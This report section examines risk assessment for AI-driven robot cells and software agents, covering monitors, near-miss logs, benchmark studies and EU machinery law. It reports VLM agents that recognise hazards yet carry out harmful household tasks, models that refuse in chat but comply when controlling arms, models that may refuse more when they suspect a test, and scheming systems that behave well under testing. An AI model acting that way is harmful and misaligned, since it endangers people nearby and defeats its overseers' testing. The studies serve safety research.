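They judge every monitor by three quantities. The safety gain is the share of dangerous cases it rejects, the residual hazard is the share it lets through, and the availability cost is the share of safe cases it rejects by mistake. An invented example shows the trade-off. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error on 10 of 10,000 images, and a monitor rejects nine of these along with 5 per cent of the safe images, or about 500.

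| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous images | 9 | 1 |
| Safe images | about 500 | about 9,490 |

This monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous errors, but 98 per cent of its alarms are false. At 25 images per second, it would raise all 500 false alarms within seven minutes, though many would come in clusters. If every false alarm stopped the arm, somebody would soon switch the monitor off. A higher threshold would reduce the interruptions but miss more of the dangerous errors.

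False alarms disrupt a system even more when it needs an unbroken series of images. The camera system of Thumm and colleagues predicts movement from the last 50 body positions. If a detector rejected 5 per cent of images independently and the system needed all 50, it would have no valid prediction 92.3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The researchers therefore fill gaps with positions from earlier predictions and require only the latest three to come from accepted images. In their test, this reduced the share of unusable position histories from 16.6 to 12.6 per cent but increased the average prediction error by 1.9 per cent. The software still accepted a new prediction in only about three quarters of time steps. In the rest it continued with an old one, for which the calibrated coverage no longer holds.

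The detector distinguished normal images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 out of 1, but it was much worse at finding the errors that matter for safety. In the failure-rate test, filtering out suspicious inputs removed only 2 of the 436 prediction failures. The calculated upper limit rose slightly, from 9.48 to 9.50 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which suggests that the discarded inputs were no more dangerous than the rest. A network can make a correct prediction on an unfamiliar image and a wrong one on a normal image, so engineers should test a detector on the network's actual failures.

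Detection also takes time. The two detectors in this system took about 45 of the 66 milliseconds needed for each prediction. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 7 centimetres in 45 milliseconds, so the protective distance has to include those 7 centimetres.

### A monitor with machine-checked proofs

The software that turns measurements into an action can contain mistakes even when the measurements are perfect. Rashid (2026) addresses this problem in *LeanSafeHRC* with a monitor written in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. The monitor's settings are a warning distance, a shorter stop distance, a maximum speed and a maximum force.

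| Risk level | Typical cause | Permitted actions | Selected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Nobody present, or the person is beyond the warning distance | All four | Continue |
| Warning | Person within the warning distance, or robot too fast | Reduce speed, protective stop, emergency stop | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Person within the stop distance, or force too high | Protective stop, emergency stop | Protective stop |
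| Emergency | Emergency signal | Emergency stop | Emergency stop |

The monitor first determines a risk level from the distance. A speed or force violation or an emergency signal can raise this level but never lower it. The monitor then selects the least restrictive permitted action, so a robot that only needs to slow down does not stop.

Rashid proved three main properties for every possible combination of settings and measurements. The selected action is always permitted at the computed risk level, the robot continues unrestricted only if that level is "safe", and no permitted action would interfere less with the work. Testing could never cover every combination, but Rashid also ran seven scenarios, and the results agreed with the proofs. The proofs apply directly to the program that runs, so there is no separate implementation in which a programmer could introduce an error.

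However, the proofs start from the numbers the monitor receives, so they do not cover sensing. They also do not cover the choice of thresholds, which Rashid leaves to the engineers of each cell. If somebody enters a stop distance of 0.11 metres instead of 1.1, every theorem still holds. Rashid has not yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or a live sensor.

Suppose the stop distance is 1.1 metres and the warning distance 1.5. A worker leans towards the boxes with one arm stretched out, and the hand is 0.9 metres from the robot. The network locates the worker's torso but misses the arm, so it reports a distance of 1.6 metres. Speed and force are normal.

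| | With the reported distance | With the true distance |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1.6 m | 0.9 m |
| Risk level | Safe | Danger |
| Selected action | Continue | Protective stop |

The robot continues at full speed towards a hand that is already inside the stop distance, although the monitor has computed the right answer for 1.6 metres and all three properties hold. The guarantee of least interference also prevents the monitor from slowing the robot as a precaution, because a "safe" level always leads to "continue". If the network had missed the worker completely, the monitor would have treated the cell as empty, and the robot would still have continued at full speed.

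Engineers can reduce this problem by subtracting 0.7 metres from the reading before it reaches the monitor, to allow for an undetected arm. The reading then becomes 0.9 metres and the robot stops. But the robot will also stop whenever a worker with both arms down comes within 1.8 metres. An independent scanner that measures the distance to the nearest object would prevent many of these extra stops.

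### Cells that keep learning

The classifier in Fraunhofer Italia's sorting cell changes during use. In the lights-off experiment, Rimawi and Todescato measured performance as the share of the last five objects that the arm sorted without help. They set the acceptable level at 0.40, or two objects out of five, which was the lowest value under normal light. They treated a fall to 0 as a disruption and considered the cell recovered once performance had stayed at an acceptable level for at least 34 objects, the length of the normal period.

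Rimawi later compared four policies for choosing whether the arm or the worker handles the next object during a disruption. The first is the cell's built-in confidence threshold, and the second gives each option a weighted score for speed of recovery and environmental cost. The third treats these two aims as players in a game who prefer different options but gain more by agreeing. The fourth uses reinforcement learning to find choices that lead to high classifier confidence. Each policy had one run on the real robot, and all four runs relied on the built-in threshold after the lights came back on.

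| Policy in the dark | Arm's share of the work in the dark | Recovered in the dark? | Arm's share after the lights returned | Recovered again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in threshold | 53% | Yes | 49% | Yes |
| Weighted score | 76% | No | 39% | No |
| Game | 74% | Yes | 43% | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 91% | Yes | 58% | No |

With one run each, chance could explain some of these differences. Rimawi also simulated each policy a hundred times. In simulated darkness, the average disruption lasted for 138 objects with the built-in threshold and 115 with reinforcement learning. All three added policies left less work to the human.

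The reinforcement-learning policy needed more computation. On the real robot, its average carbon emissions in the dark were about two thirds higher than under normal light. This is probably not a serious obstacle, because running the cell's software on one computer instead of three halved the emissions of a two-hour run.

The classifier's tendency to forget normal light while it adapts to the dark is harder to deal with, and it gets worse with each change. When Rimawi switched repeatedly between normal and disrupted images, performance was below the acceptable level for about a quarter of the first disruption and around 60 per cent of the third and fourth. With reinforcement learning, it was below that level for at most 15 per cent of any disruption.

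The cell's managers can also stop the classifier from learning during a disruption. Rimawi and colleagues explain that if the classifier learns from the disrupted data, it soon needs less support but is more likely to fail again after the repair. Without learning, it keeps its earlier knowledge but depends on the support software until the repair. Pausing learning makes sense if an electrician will replace the lamp within the hour, but the classifier has to adapt if the firm has permanently changed the lighting.

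These results measure how much the arm does by itself, not injury risk. The policy decides who sorts the next object, so the arm's share can rise just because the policy chooses the arm more often. The reinforcement-learning policy's reward comes from the classifier's confidence, so a confident mistake is rewarded as much as an equally confident correct answer. Rimawi also reports some drops in performance that the monitoring failed to detect. Relying less on the worker could reduce risk by keeping hands away from the arm, or increase it by letting a classifier in poor light direct more of the arm's movements. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to count how often the arm came too close to someone.

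### What accident data can show

Injury records measure harm directly, but they are a poor guide to collaborative robots. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019 in which robot-related work injured an operator, 355 of them in manufacturing. The count confirms that robots regularly injure people, and investigators can trace the causes of individual cases.

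Rates are harder to interpret. According to the same paper, manufacturing had 96 per cent of the accidents and 89 per cent of the industrial robots, so it had about three times as many accidents per robot as other sectors. The robots there may be more dangerous, or people may spend more time close to them. Only data on hours of exposure could distinguish between these explanations. The figures also combine all industrial robots, so they cannot be used to assess collaborative ones. To connect an accident with a learned component, investigators would need to know which version of the model was running and what it had detected.

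A single firm has too few accidents to learn from. Suppose it runs ten cells for 2,000 hours a year each, and each has one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d. The firm would see one such failure every 50 years on average. If the true rate were ten times as high, it would still have a 37 per cent chance of five years without any. A clean accident record is therefore weak evidence that the cells are as safe as assessed.

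### Recording near misses

Near misses happen far more often. The hypothetical sorting cell violates its distance limit about nine times in a 40-hour week. If the count jumps to 18, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce 18 or more violations in only about one week in 200. This calculation assumes that the violations are independent, so engineers should count ten violations caused by one failed lamp as one event.

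A useful entry records the time, the distance, the speeds of the arm and the hand, the light level, the model version, a few seconds of images and which safeguard stopped the arm. With these details, engineers can add the case to their simulations and check whether the risk model contains the conditions that led to it.

The log must not depend on the network alone, because a hand the network misses would leave no entry, and the log would show fewer problems as the network got worse. If an independent scanner stops the arm while the network detects nothing in the cell, the network has probably missed a person, though engineers still need to rule out a passing trolley. Workers can report events that no sensor detects, such as a sleeve nearly catching on the gripper, but they will be less willing to do so if managers use the log to assign blame.

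Near misses are only an indirect measure of injuries. A brighter lamp might prevent most cases in which a robot arm brushes against a sleeve, but have no effect on the rare case in which the arm traps a hand. Engineers therefore need to track different types of near miss separately, especially those that could have caused serious injury.

### When to repeat the assessment

A firm should decide in advance what will trigger a new assessment, because it is easy to explain away each small change when it happens. For the sorting cell, reasonable triggers would be:

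- the light, belt speed, products or gripper go outside the range that the assessment covered
- near misses become clearly more frequent than the simulations predicted, or one occurs that the risk model doesn't include
- somebody changes a safety threshold or installs a new version of a model.

A model update can lower the overall error rate but increase the risk to some workers. Suppose the old network missed 20 hands in 10,000 test images and the new one misses 12, but nine of those 12 are hands that the old network detected. If all nine belong to workers reaching in from the left, the update has made the cell more dangerous for them. After an update, engineers should run both versions on the same images, examine every new miss, and then repeat the closed-loop tests for the affected situations.

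This procedure can't keep up with a classifier that changes after every cube. One solution is to let a copy learn during the shift while the tested version keeps working. Engineers can then test the copy and install it overnight if it passes. The disadvantage is that a worker who corrects the arm in the morning will see the same mistake all day.

Alternatively, the engineers can do an assessment that holds for any classifier. They assume that the arm always chooses the worst possible box and that a hand is always within reach, and they set the speed cap and the independent safeguards accordingly. The classifier can then learn without affecting the safety case, and the engineers need to reassess the cell only when the arm, the tool, the objects, the layout or the safeguards change.

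## What changes with open-ended instructions and with AI that works only in software?

Engineers can assume the worst about every decision in the sorting cell because the arm has only a few boxes to choose from. A robot that follows instructions in ordinary language has no fixed list of choices. Large models now turn requests such as "close the microwave" into movement in two ways. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text, can act as an agent that calls ready-made motions such as picking and placing. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs the arm's movements directly.

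Engineers can still assess such a robot for a single task, but they can't list all its tasks in advance, because users make up new ones while using it. They also don't know which domain features to measure. *HazardArena* (2026) uses pairs of scenes, one safe and one unsafe, that have the same layout and require the same movement. Closing a microwave is harmless in an empty kitchen but dangerous if a cat is in the door's path, even though the lighting and the arm's speed are the same. The risk depends on details such as whether a burner is lit, a can is pressurised or a bottle contains bleach, and no list of such details would be complete.

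Harm can also occur without any error. In the sorting cell, the danger began when a network missed a hand or misjudged a colour. A kitchen robot might identify the can and the burner correctly, move as planned, and cause an explosion by doing what the user asked. A failure table would not include this hazard, because no part has failed.

### Recognising a hazard and acting anyway

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, tested twelve VLM agents in 91 hazardous scenes in simulated households. Each scene has a condition that the simulator can check, such as a lit burner with a tissue box on it, much like an event condition in RiskML. None of the tasks can be completed safely, so the agent should refuse. In a separate test, the researchers showed the models the same images and instructions and asked only whether following the instructions would be risky.

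| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when acting | Caused harm | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 93% | 25% | 47% | 28% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 91% | 8% | 70% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93% | 3% | 3% | 94% |

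Qwen3-VL-235B caused little harm because it could hardly do the tasks. The twelve agents averaged a 27 per cent refusal rate and a 37 per cent harm rate. In about half of the harmful runs, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard in its written notes. Claude Fable 5.2 more often noticed a danger but guarded against the wrong one. In one run, it kept the gripper clear of a baby but put medicine next to the baby.

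Poisoning tasks led to harm most often, in 61 per cent of runs. They asked the robot to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaner next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten, which looks like ordinary tidying. A reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm across all categories from 37 to 30 per cent. This suggests that inattention is part of the problem, though most of the harm remained.

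Tests on a real robot had similar results. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) used five requests. Four would have the robot put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster or a lithium power bank in water, or mix ammonia with bleach. The fifth was to stab "the thing that's not the bread" while a baby doll was on the table. When a user asked for step-by-step instructions in text, seven models refused 73 per cent of the time. When six of them controlled the real gripper, they refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. The refusal rate in the matching simulation was 19 per cent, so here the simulator was a good guide to the real robot.

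Missing information doesn't explain the difference. When the models were given a list of the objects and told in text that they controlled a robot, they refused the power-bank task in 68 of 70 samples. When they had the same list and actually controlled the simulated robot, they never refused it. In the real pouring trials, Claude Fable 5.1 read both labels in 21 of 22 cases and tried to pour in 18 of those 21.

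The study used only one wording per task and few trials per model. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety, since stabbing a doll hurts nobody. Half of the doll refusals made before the arm moved were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. Sun and colleagues add that models probably refuse more often when they suspect a test, so they could refuse even less often in a real kitchen.

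Neither study provides a probability of harm at work or at home, because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous scenes. Suppose a robot receives 50 instructions a day and one in 10,000 is as dangerous as those in the simulated scenes. If the robot causes harm in 37 per cent of those cases, it would do so about once every 18 months. If one instruction in 1,000 is that dangerous, it would cause harm about once every eight weeks. For the sorting cell, a light meter could measure how often the lighting is dangerous. For open-ended instructions, engineers would need a record of what people ask for and what their kitchens look like at the time, and both will change as people learn what the robot can do.

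### Models that output only movements

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) concludes that any check on an instruction must come from outside the VLA, because a VLA cannot refuse in words. The study also used a simple statistical test on the models' internal values to separate harmful from harmless instructions. The test worked almost perfectly on the underlying language models but much less well after robot training, especially when the instruction only implied the harm.

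The VLAs in the household scenes caused less harm than most of the capable VLM agents, but only because they were clumsy. When Chang and colleagues trained one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations with the same kinds of objects, it completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate rose from 19 to 35 per cent. A firm that assesses an early version and later installs a more skilful one could therefore nearly double the risk without changing anything else in the workplace.

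Training can also teach a VLA to stay still. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) scored predicted movements in situations where the only safe response was to do nothing. Seven VLAs moved in 96 to 100 per cent of cases. Safety training cut another model's rate from 98.9 to 9.7 per cent, and to 0.5 per cent when a hand was in danger. A rate of 9.7 per cent is still far too high for a safeguard that has to work alone. A model that never moved would score perfectly, so engineers have to combine this measure with a test of ordinary work.

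### What developers report

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the layers of protection that Google DeepMind uses with its robotics models, from reasoning about whether an action makes sense to conventional collision avoidance. The company's benchmark in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) draws on hospital injury reports and on operating limits from industrial robotics. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, every major model tested violated at least 30 per cent of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old.

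*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced another benchmark, which measures whether the reasoning model that directs a VLA refuses unsafe commands and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the reasoning model stopped a humanoid when a person was near and let it resume only once the area was clear. To use this result in a risk assessment, engineers would need to know how often the model misses an approaching person and how late it reacts. In a different test, which involved finding when an event happened in a video, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average. A person walks about 1.5 metres in that time, which is more than the protective distance in the earlier example.

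Google DeepMind doesn't offer the model as a safeguard. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the company's page about the previous generation, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". An integrator who accepts these statements can't count the model's safe behaviour towards a performance level.

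In November 2026 the company released another version, which Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) calls its most capable VLA. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports two figures from the same time: Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into unsafe behaviour, and a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz had a success rate of 96 per cent. The first figure concerns deliberate attacks, but in the household scenes, where ordinary requests were enough to cause harm, Gemini 4 Argon still caused harm in 24 per cent of runs.

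The second figure measures success at the job. If the pilot's robot packed one item a minute, it would fail 2.4 times an hour. For the cell to meet performance level d, no more than about one in 2.4 million of those failures could be dangerous. Most failed picks are probably harmless, but nobody can tell from a success rate whether the dangerous fraction is that small.

### Which protective measures still work

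Force and distance limits that don't depend on the model still work, and they are especially useful against clumsiness. In *LEASH* (2026), which adds safety checks around robot agents, GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people in simulation even with the checks. A cap on the arm's energy would make such collisions milder.

But the limits don't prevent harm that comes from the objects. An arm that moves at 0.1 metres per second can still mix bleach with ammonia or leave pills beside a child. To prevent this, engineers have to restrict what the robot can reach. If a packing station contains only boxes and cardboard, most of the dangerous instructions in these studies become impossible to carry out, however the model interprets them. A fixed list of permitted tasks also lets engineers use the usual method again, because they can analyse each task before adding it. The disadvantage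 is that the firm gives up much of the flexibility for which it bought a general-purpose model.

Checks on individual instructions allow more freedom. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that carries out a small hazard analysis of every command before the robot moves. It records the mechanism and severity of each hazard, lists missing information and notes whether that information is critical to the decision. This moves hazard identification from the design stage to the time of use. If a language model does the analysis, the results will be subject to the weaknesses of such models, including their poor record on causal chains.

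The gap between judging and acting suggests an even simpler check, asking a model whether an instruction is risky before passing it on. Ten of the twelve models in the household study would have flagged more than 87 per cent of the dangerous instructions. However, if a user gave 50 instructions a day and the check wrongly blocked 5 per cent of them, the user would face two or three mistaken refusals.

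Outside checks can greatly reduce harm. With those in *LEASH*, GPT-6 Astra's harm rate in simulation fell from 11.2 per cent to zero. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra, also caused no harm in 13 runs each on a real robot, though 13 clean runs are compatible with a true harm rate of up to 21 per cent. Grok 4.7 still caused harm in five of its 13 runs. Hardware still needs care after a clean result in simulation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey, mentions an evaluation in which real-robot tests were stopped after unsafe actions damaged equipment.

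Monitoring also remains useful, but each log entry should now include the instruction and the objects involved. An unfamiliar kind of request should then trigger a review, just as a light level outside the assessed range would.

### When a stop makes the robot fall

Nearly every safeguard described so far works by stopping the robot. An arm bolted to a bench is normally safe when it stands still, but a humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts the power while the robot is taking a step, it may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, more than 1,000 times the limit for a blunt contact with a hand. Only part of that energy would go into the person, but even a small part would be too much.

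Wen (2026), in *Toward Machine Risk Perception*, collected 126 events from research papers, industrial reports and online videos and sorted them into twelve types of accident. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 cases (14.3 per cent), and six cases were mishaps during stopping or restarting. Half of the events came from videos, so the shares depend on what people happened to film or write down and can't be used as accident rates.

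About 73 per cent of the accidents involved two or more warning signs, such as a slipping foot and a sudden twist of the torso, within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Wen proposes a score that rises with the number of different signs and how often they recur, so that the robot can act before it loses its balance. Wen illustrates the idea with a single simulated fall, which doesn't show how often the score would miss a real fall or interrupt normal walking.

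Designers of a humanoid therefore have to define a safe state other than standing still without power, such as kneeling or sitting down under control. Before every step, a controller like SARA shield would need a verified way to reach that posture. Reaching it takes time, so the protective distance has to cover the whole manoeuvre and the area where the robot could fall if the manoeuvre fails.

### Collaborators without bodies

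A program that suggests diagnoses, or an agent that writes code and files orders, can't hit anyone. It causes harm mostly through what people do with its output. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from fields including medicine, journalism and defence, and groups the risks into six clusters. For each cluster, the table adds an illustration set in a hospital that uses AI to read scans, and something the hospital could measure.

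| Cluster | Illustration | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Trust miscalibration | A doctor accepts a wrong reading or rejects a right one | Share of wrong and right readings that doctors accept |
| Cognitive burden | Constant alerts wear the doctor out | Share of alerts dismissed without a look |
| Accountability gap | Nobody knows who made the final decision | Share of decisions without a named owner |
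| Capability erosion | Doctors get worse at reading scans alone | Accuracy on scans read without AI |
| Goal misalignment | The software favours speed over thoroughness | Patient outcomes |
| AI anxiety and technostress | Staff fear for their jobs and burn out | Surveys, sick leave, resignations |

Research has found that people rely on AI both too much and too little. In the work that Ahmed and colleagues review, people accept fluent and confident output without checking it, but they may also reject an accurate system after seeing it make one mistake. Explanations don't always help, because detailed ones can overload a busy clinician, who then falls back on shortcuts and trusts the recommendation anyway. Measures that force people to think before accepting advice can add work and frustration.

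The taxonomy also proposes that these risks trigger one another. Too much checking leads people to take shortcuts, shortcuts lead to over-reliance, and long reliance erodes skill, which makes people more dependent still. Each link is plausible, and the review cites studies for many of them. But Ahmed and colleagues did no experiments, and they describe the strength and direction of the proposed links as "largely untested". They also note that the field relies on short laboratory studies, whereas loss of skill may take months or years to appear. The model is therefore more useful as a checklist for identifying hazards than for calculating how one risk raises another.

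### Can likelihood and severity still be estimated?

The method could extend to AI that works only in software, since none of its basic terms require a robot. RiskML grew out of work on choosing software components. For a medical decision aid, the risk event could be that a doctor acts on a wrong recommendation. Its likelihood is the share of recommendations that are wrong multiplied by the share of those that the doctor accepts. Researchers can measure how often doctors accept wrong recommendations by giving them archived cases in which some of the advice is deliberately wrong.

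An invented example shows why both factors are needed. Suppose an aid gives wrong advice in 10 of 100 cases and doctors accept 30 per cent of that advice, which leads to three wrong decisions. An update reduces the aid's errors to four. Because doctors now see so few mistakes, they stop checking and accept 90 per cent of the wrong advice. This leads to 3.6 wrong decisions on average, slightly more than before the update, even though the aid is more accurate. An engineer who assumed that the doctors' behaviour would stay the same would have predicted 1.2.

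Limits on severity also carry over. A €500 cap on each order a purchasing agent places works whatever the model outputs, much like a speed cap on a robot arm. But software can repeat a mistake much faster than an arm can. A thousand bad €500 orders in an hour would cost €500,000, so the agent also needs a limit on its total spending. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out similar limits for a fictional maker of collaborative robots that wants an AI agent to write its code. The firm requires a very low risk of physical harm and keeps losses from faulty code below $10 million. As this example shows, an agent that works only in software can still write code that controls a physical arm.

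However, critics can argue that the numbers are unreliable outside the laboratory. Acceptance rates depend on fatigue, time pressure and recent experience with the aid, and doctors who know that they are in a test probably check more carefully. Planting wrong advice in real treatment would avoid that problem but endanger patients. Many decisions also have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count the wrong ones. People lose skill gradually, with no single event to record, and the harm may stay hidden until the software is unavailable. The fictional robot maker's safety team must also consider scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. Such a system could behave well throughout testing, so a long record without failures would be weak evidence about its later behaviour.

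The objection holds for open-ended use but is too broad for narrow tasks. When an aid does one job and the correct answer eventually becomes known, as with many scans, a hospital can estimate the likelihood and severity of harm when its own staff use the aid, and repeat the estimate after each update. It can track doctors' skill by having them read some scans unaided every month. It can address unclear responsibility without estimating a probability, by settling in advance who makes the final decision and giving that person enough time to disagree with the software. For an agent with a broad range of tasks, as for a robot in a kitchen, a single failure rate would depend mostly on the choice of test cases. Engineers do better to limit what such systems can reach, spend or delete, and to widen those limits one task at a time, after assessing each task.

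## What do laws and standards require?

European law requires manufacturers to assess the risks of a robot cell before they sell it. As of December 2026, the rules specific to machines that learn do not yet apply. The first take effect on 20 January 2027, and more must follow by 2 August 2028. These rules require much stricter checks for a learned component that protects the worker than for one that only performs the task.

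| Date | What applies in the EU | Effect on a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive of 2006 | The manufacturer must assess risks, but there are no special rules for learning |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation | Safety functions that rely on "self-evolving" machine learning need independent assessment |
| From 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as hiring | None, unless the firm also uses AI to evaluate its workers |
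| By 2 August 2028 | New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | The AI Act's risk-management duty reaches learned safety functions indirectly |

### The risk-management duty in the AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its ninth article requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to manage risks throughout the system's life. The current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, has four steps:

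1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any further risks that emerge from data collected after the system goes on sale.
4. Adopt measures that address the identified risks.

The provider first has to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, then inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The total matters because small risks add up. Twenty hazards that each cause one injury per ten million hours together cause two injuries per million hours.

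The provider must also test the system before selling it, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen beforehand, so that it can't decide what is good enough after seeing the results. But the article contains no figures, so one provider could accept a network that misses one hand in 1,000, while another could allow only one miss in 100,000. The article doesn't require closed-loop testing either, although a provider who tested only on stored images would struggle to show that the system works consistently in its intended use.

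These steps are close to the ISO 12100 cycle, and a provider may combine the two in one process. Article 9 also covers fundamental rights, which for the sorting cell could include the privacy of a worker whose movements a depth sensor records all day. It applies only to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a factory runs the line with too few people, the resulting risk is largely outside the provider's duty.

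### How machinery left the AI Act's high-risk rules

Under the AI Act, a robot's learned component counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and those laws require an independent body to assess the product.

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the first condition. AI used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, but AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still does, even if it mainly serves another purpose.

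The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, so Article 9 will not apply directly to a robot's safety component, even one classed as high-risk. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but hardly any apply directly to products in Section B, whose rules have to come from the law for their sector.

The European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an explanation from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, concludes that a manufacturer will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

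The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk rules, because the standards and national authorities needed to apply them were not ready. A robot cell could still come under these rules in December 2027 through the list of high-risk uses, which includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If a factory used the depth sensor's recordings to rank its staff, the ranking software would be high-risk even if the arm was safe.

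Ståhl and Romani (2026), two trade union officials, describe the period until August 2028 as a "two-year limbo" in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They give the example of a forklift with AI-assisted braking that fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. Until standards exist for the new requirements, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

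Their criticism is partly justified. The AI-specific duties to monitor a system after sale and report serious incidents will have to wait for the Commission. But from January 2027, learned safety functions will need independent assessment, and machines that evolve will have to record safety-related decisions. The forklift driver might still not see those records, because the manufacturer has to give them only to authorities checking conformity.

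### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires every manufacturer to have a machine's risks assessed and to design the machine accordingly. The steps it prescribes match those of ISO 12100. A factory that builds a cell for its own use counts as a manufacturer and has the same duties.

For machines that evolve, the assessment must include hazards that could arise later from changes the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale. The regulation also limits what the control system may do:

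- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

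A separate log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. The log would help investigators find out which version of a network was running when an accident happened.

Some general requirements also matter for learned perception. The manufacturer must supply a lamp with any machine that would be risky without one in normal ambient light. If a cell's network misses hands below 100 lux, better lighting would be a sensible fix and could also be a legal obligation. Where relevant, a machine that evolves must also communicate "what it is going to do and why". The sorting cell could show what it is going to do by lighting up the chosen box before the arm moves, but explaining why the classifier chose that box would be harder.

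Manufacturers assess most machinery themselves, including ordinary robot cells. The regulation requires outside assessment for safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions, and for machines with such systems built in. A notified body, which is an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must do this assessment. It can examine a sample of the design, assess the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. If the learned safety system is built into a larger machine, the requirement covers only that system.

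A conventional laser scanner that detects people is on a less strict list. Its manufacturer may assess it without a notified body if it meets harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A scanner and a neural network could therefore both stop the arm when a hand comes close, but go through different assessment procedures. This difference is reasonable because the criteria for adding a category to the stricter list include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty about how to assess new technology, and both apply to learned perception.

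The regulation is weaker on changes after sale. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, and a digital change can qualify. But a change counts only if the manufacturer did not plan or foresee it, and if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way that calls for specific further protection, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Suppose a factory retrains a hand-detecting network and makes it worse at recognising dark gloves. That change might not meet the definition if the remedy is simply to retrain the network again.

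### Does a network that has stopped learning count?

The sorting cell's classifier changes with every demonstration, so it is clearly self-evolving. Most networks that detect people, however, do not change after training. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, points out that the regulation has no technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether these networks need a notified body.

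An analysis published by Cristal Standards (2025) argues that "evolving" also covers networks that no longer learn, because the risk comes from the adaptive nature of machine learning and not only from continued learning. This makes sense as safety policy, since a fixed network can also miss a hand in the dark. But the wording gives some support to the opposite view, because "evolving" normally describes something that is still changing, and the duty to assess a machine's "intended evolution" concerns what happens after sale.

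Whether a fixed network counts as self-evolving also affects how the AI Act applies, because the Act treats a component as high-risk only if product law requires independent assessment. If a fixed network built into a robot cell does not count as self-evolving, its manufacturer could assess it without an outside body and would probably not have to meet the AI requirements due by August 2028. A separately sold device that uses such a network to detect people would be harder to exempt. It would be on the same list as the laser scanner, and would still need a notified body if there were no harmonised standards for its learned part.

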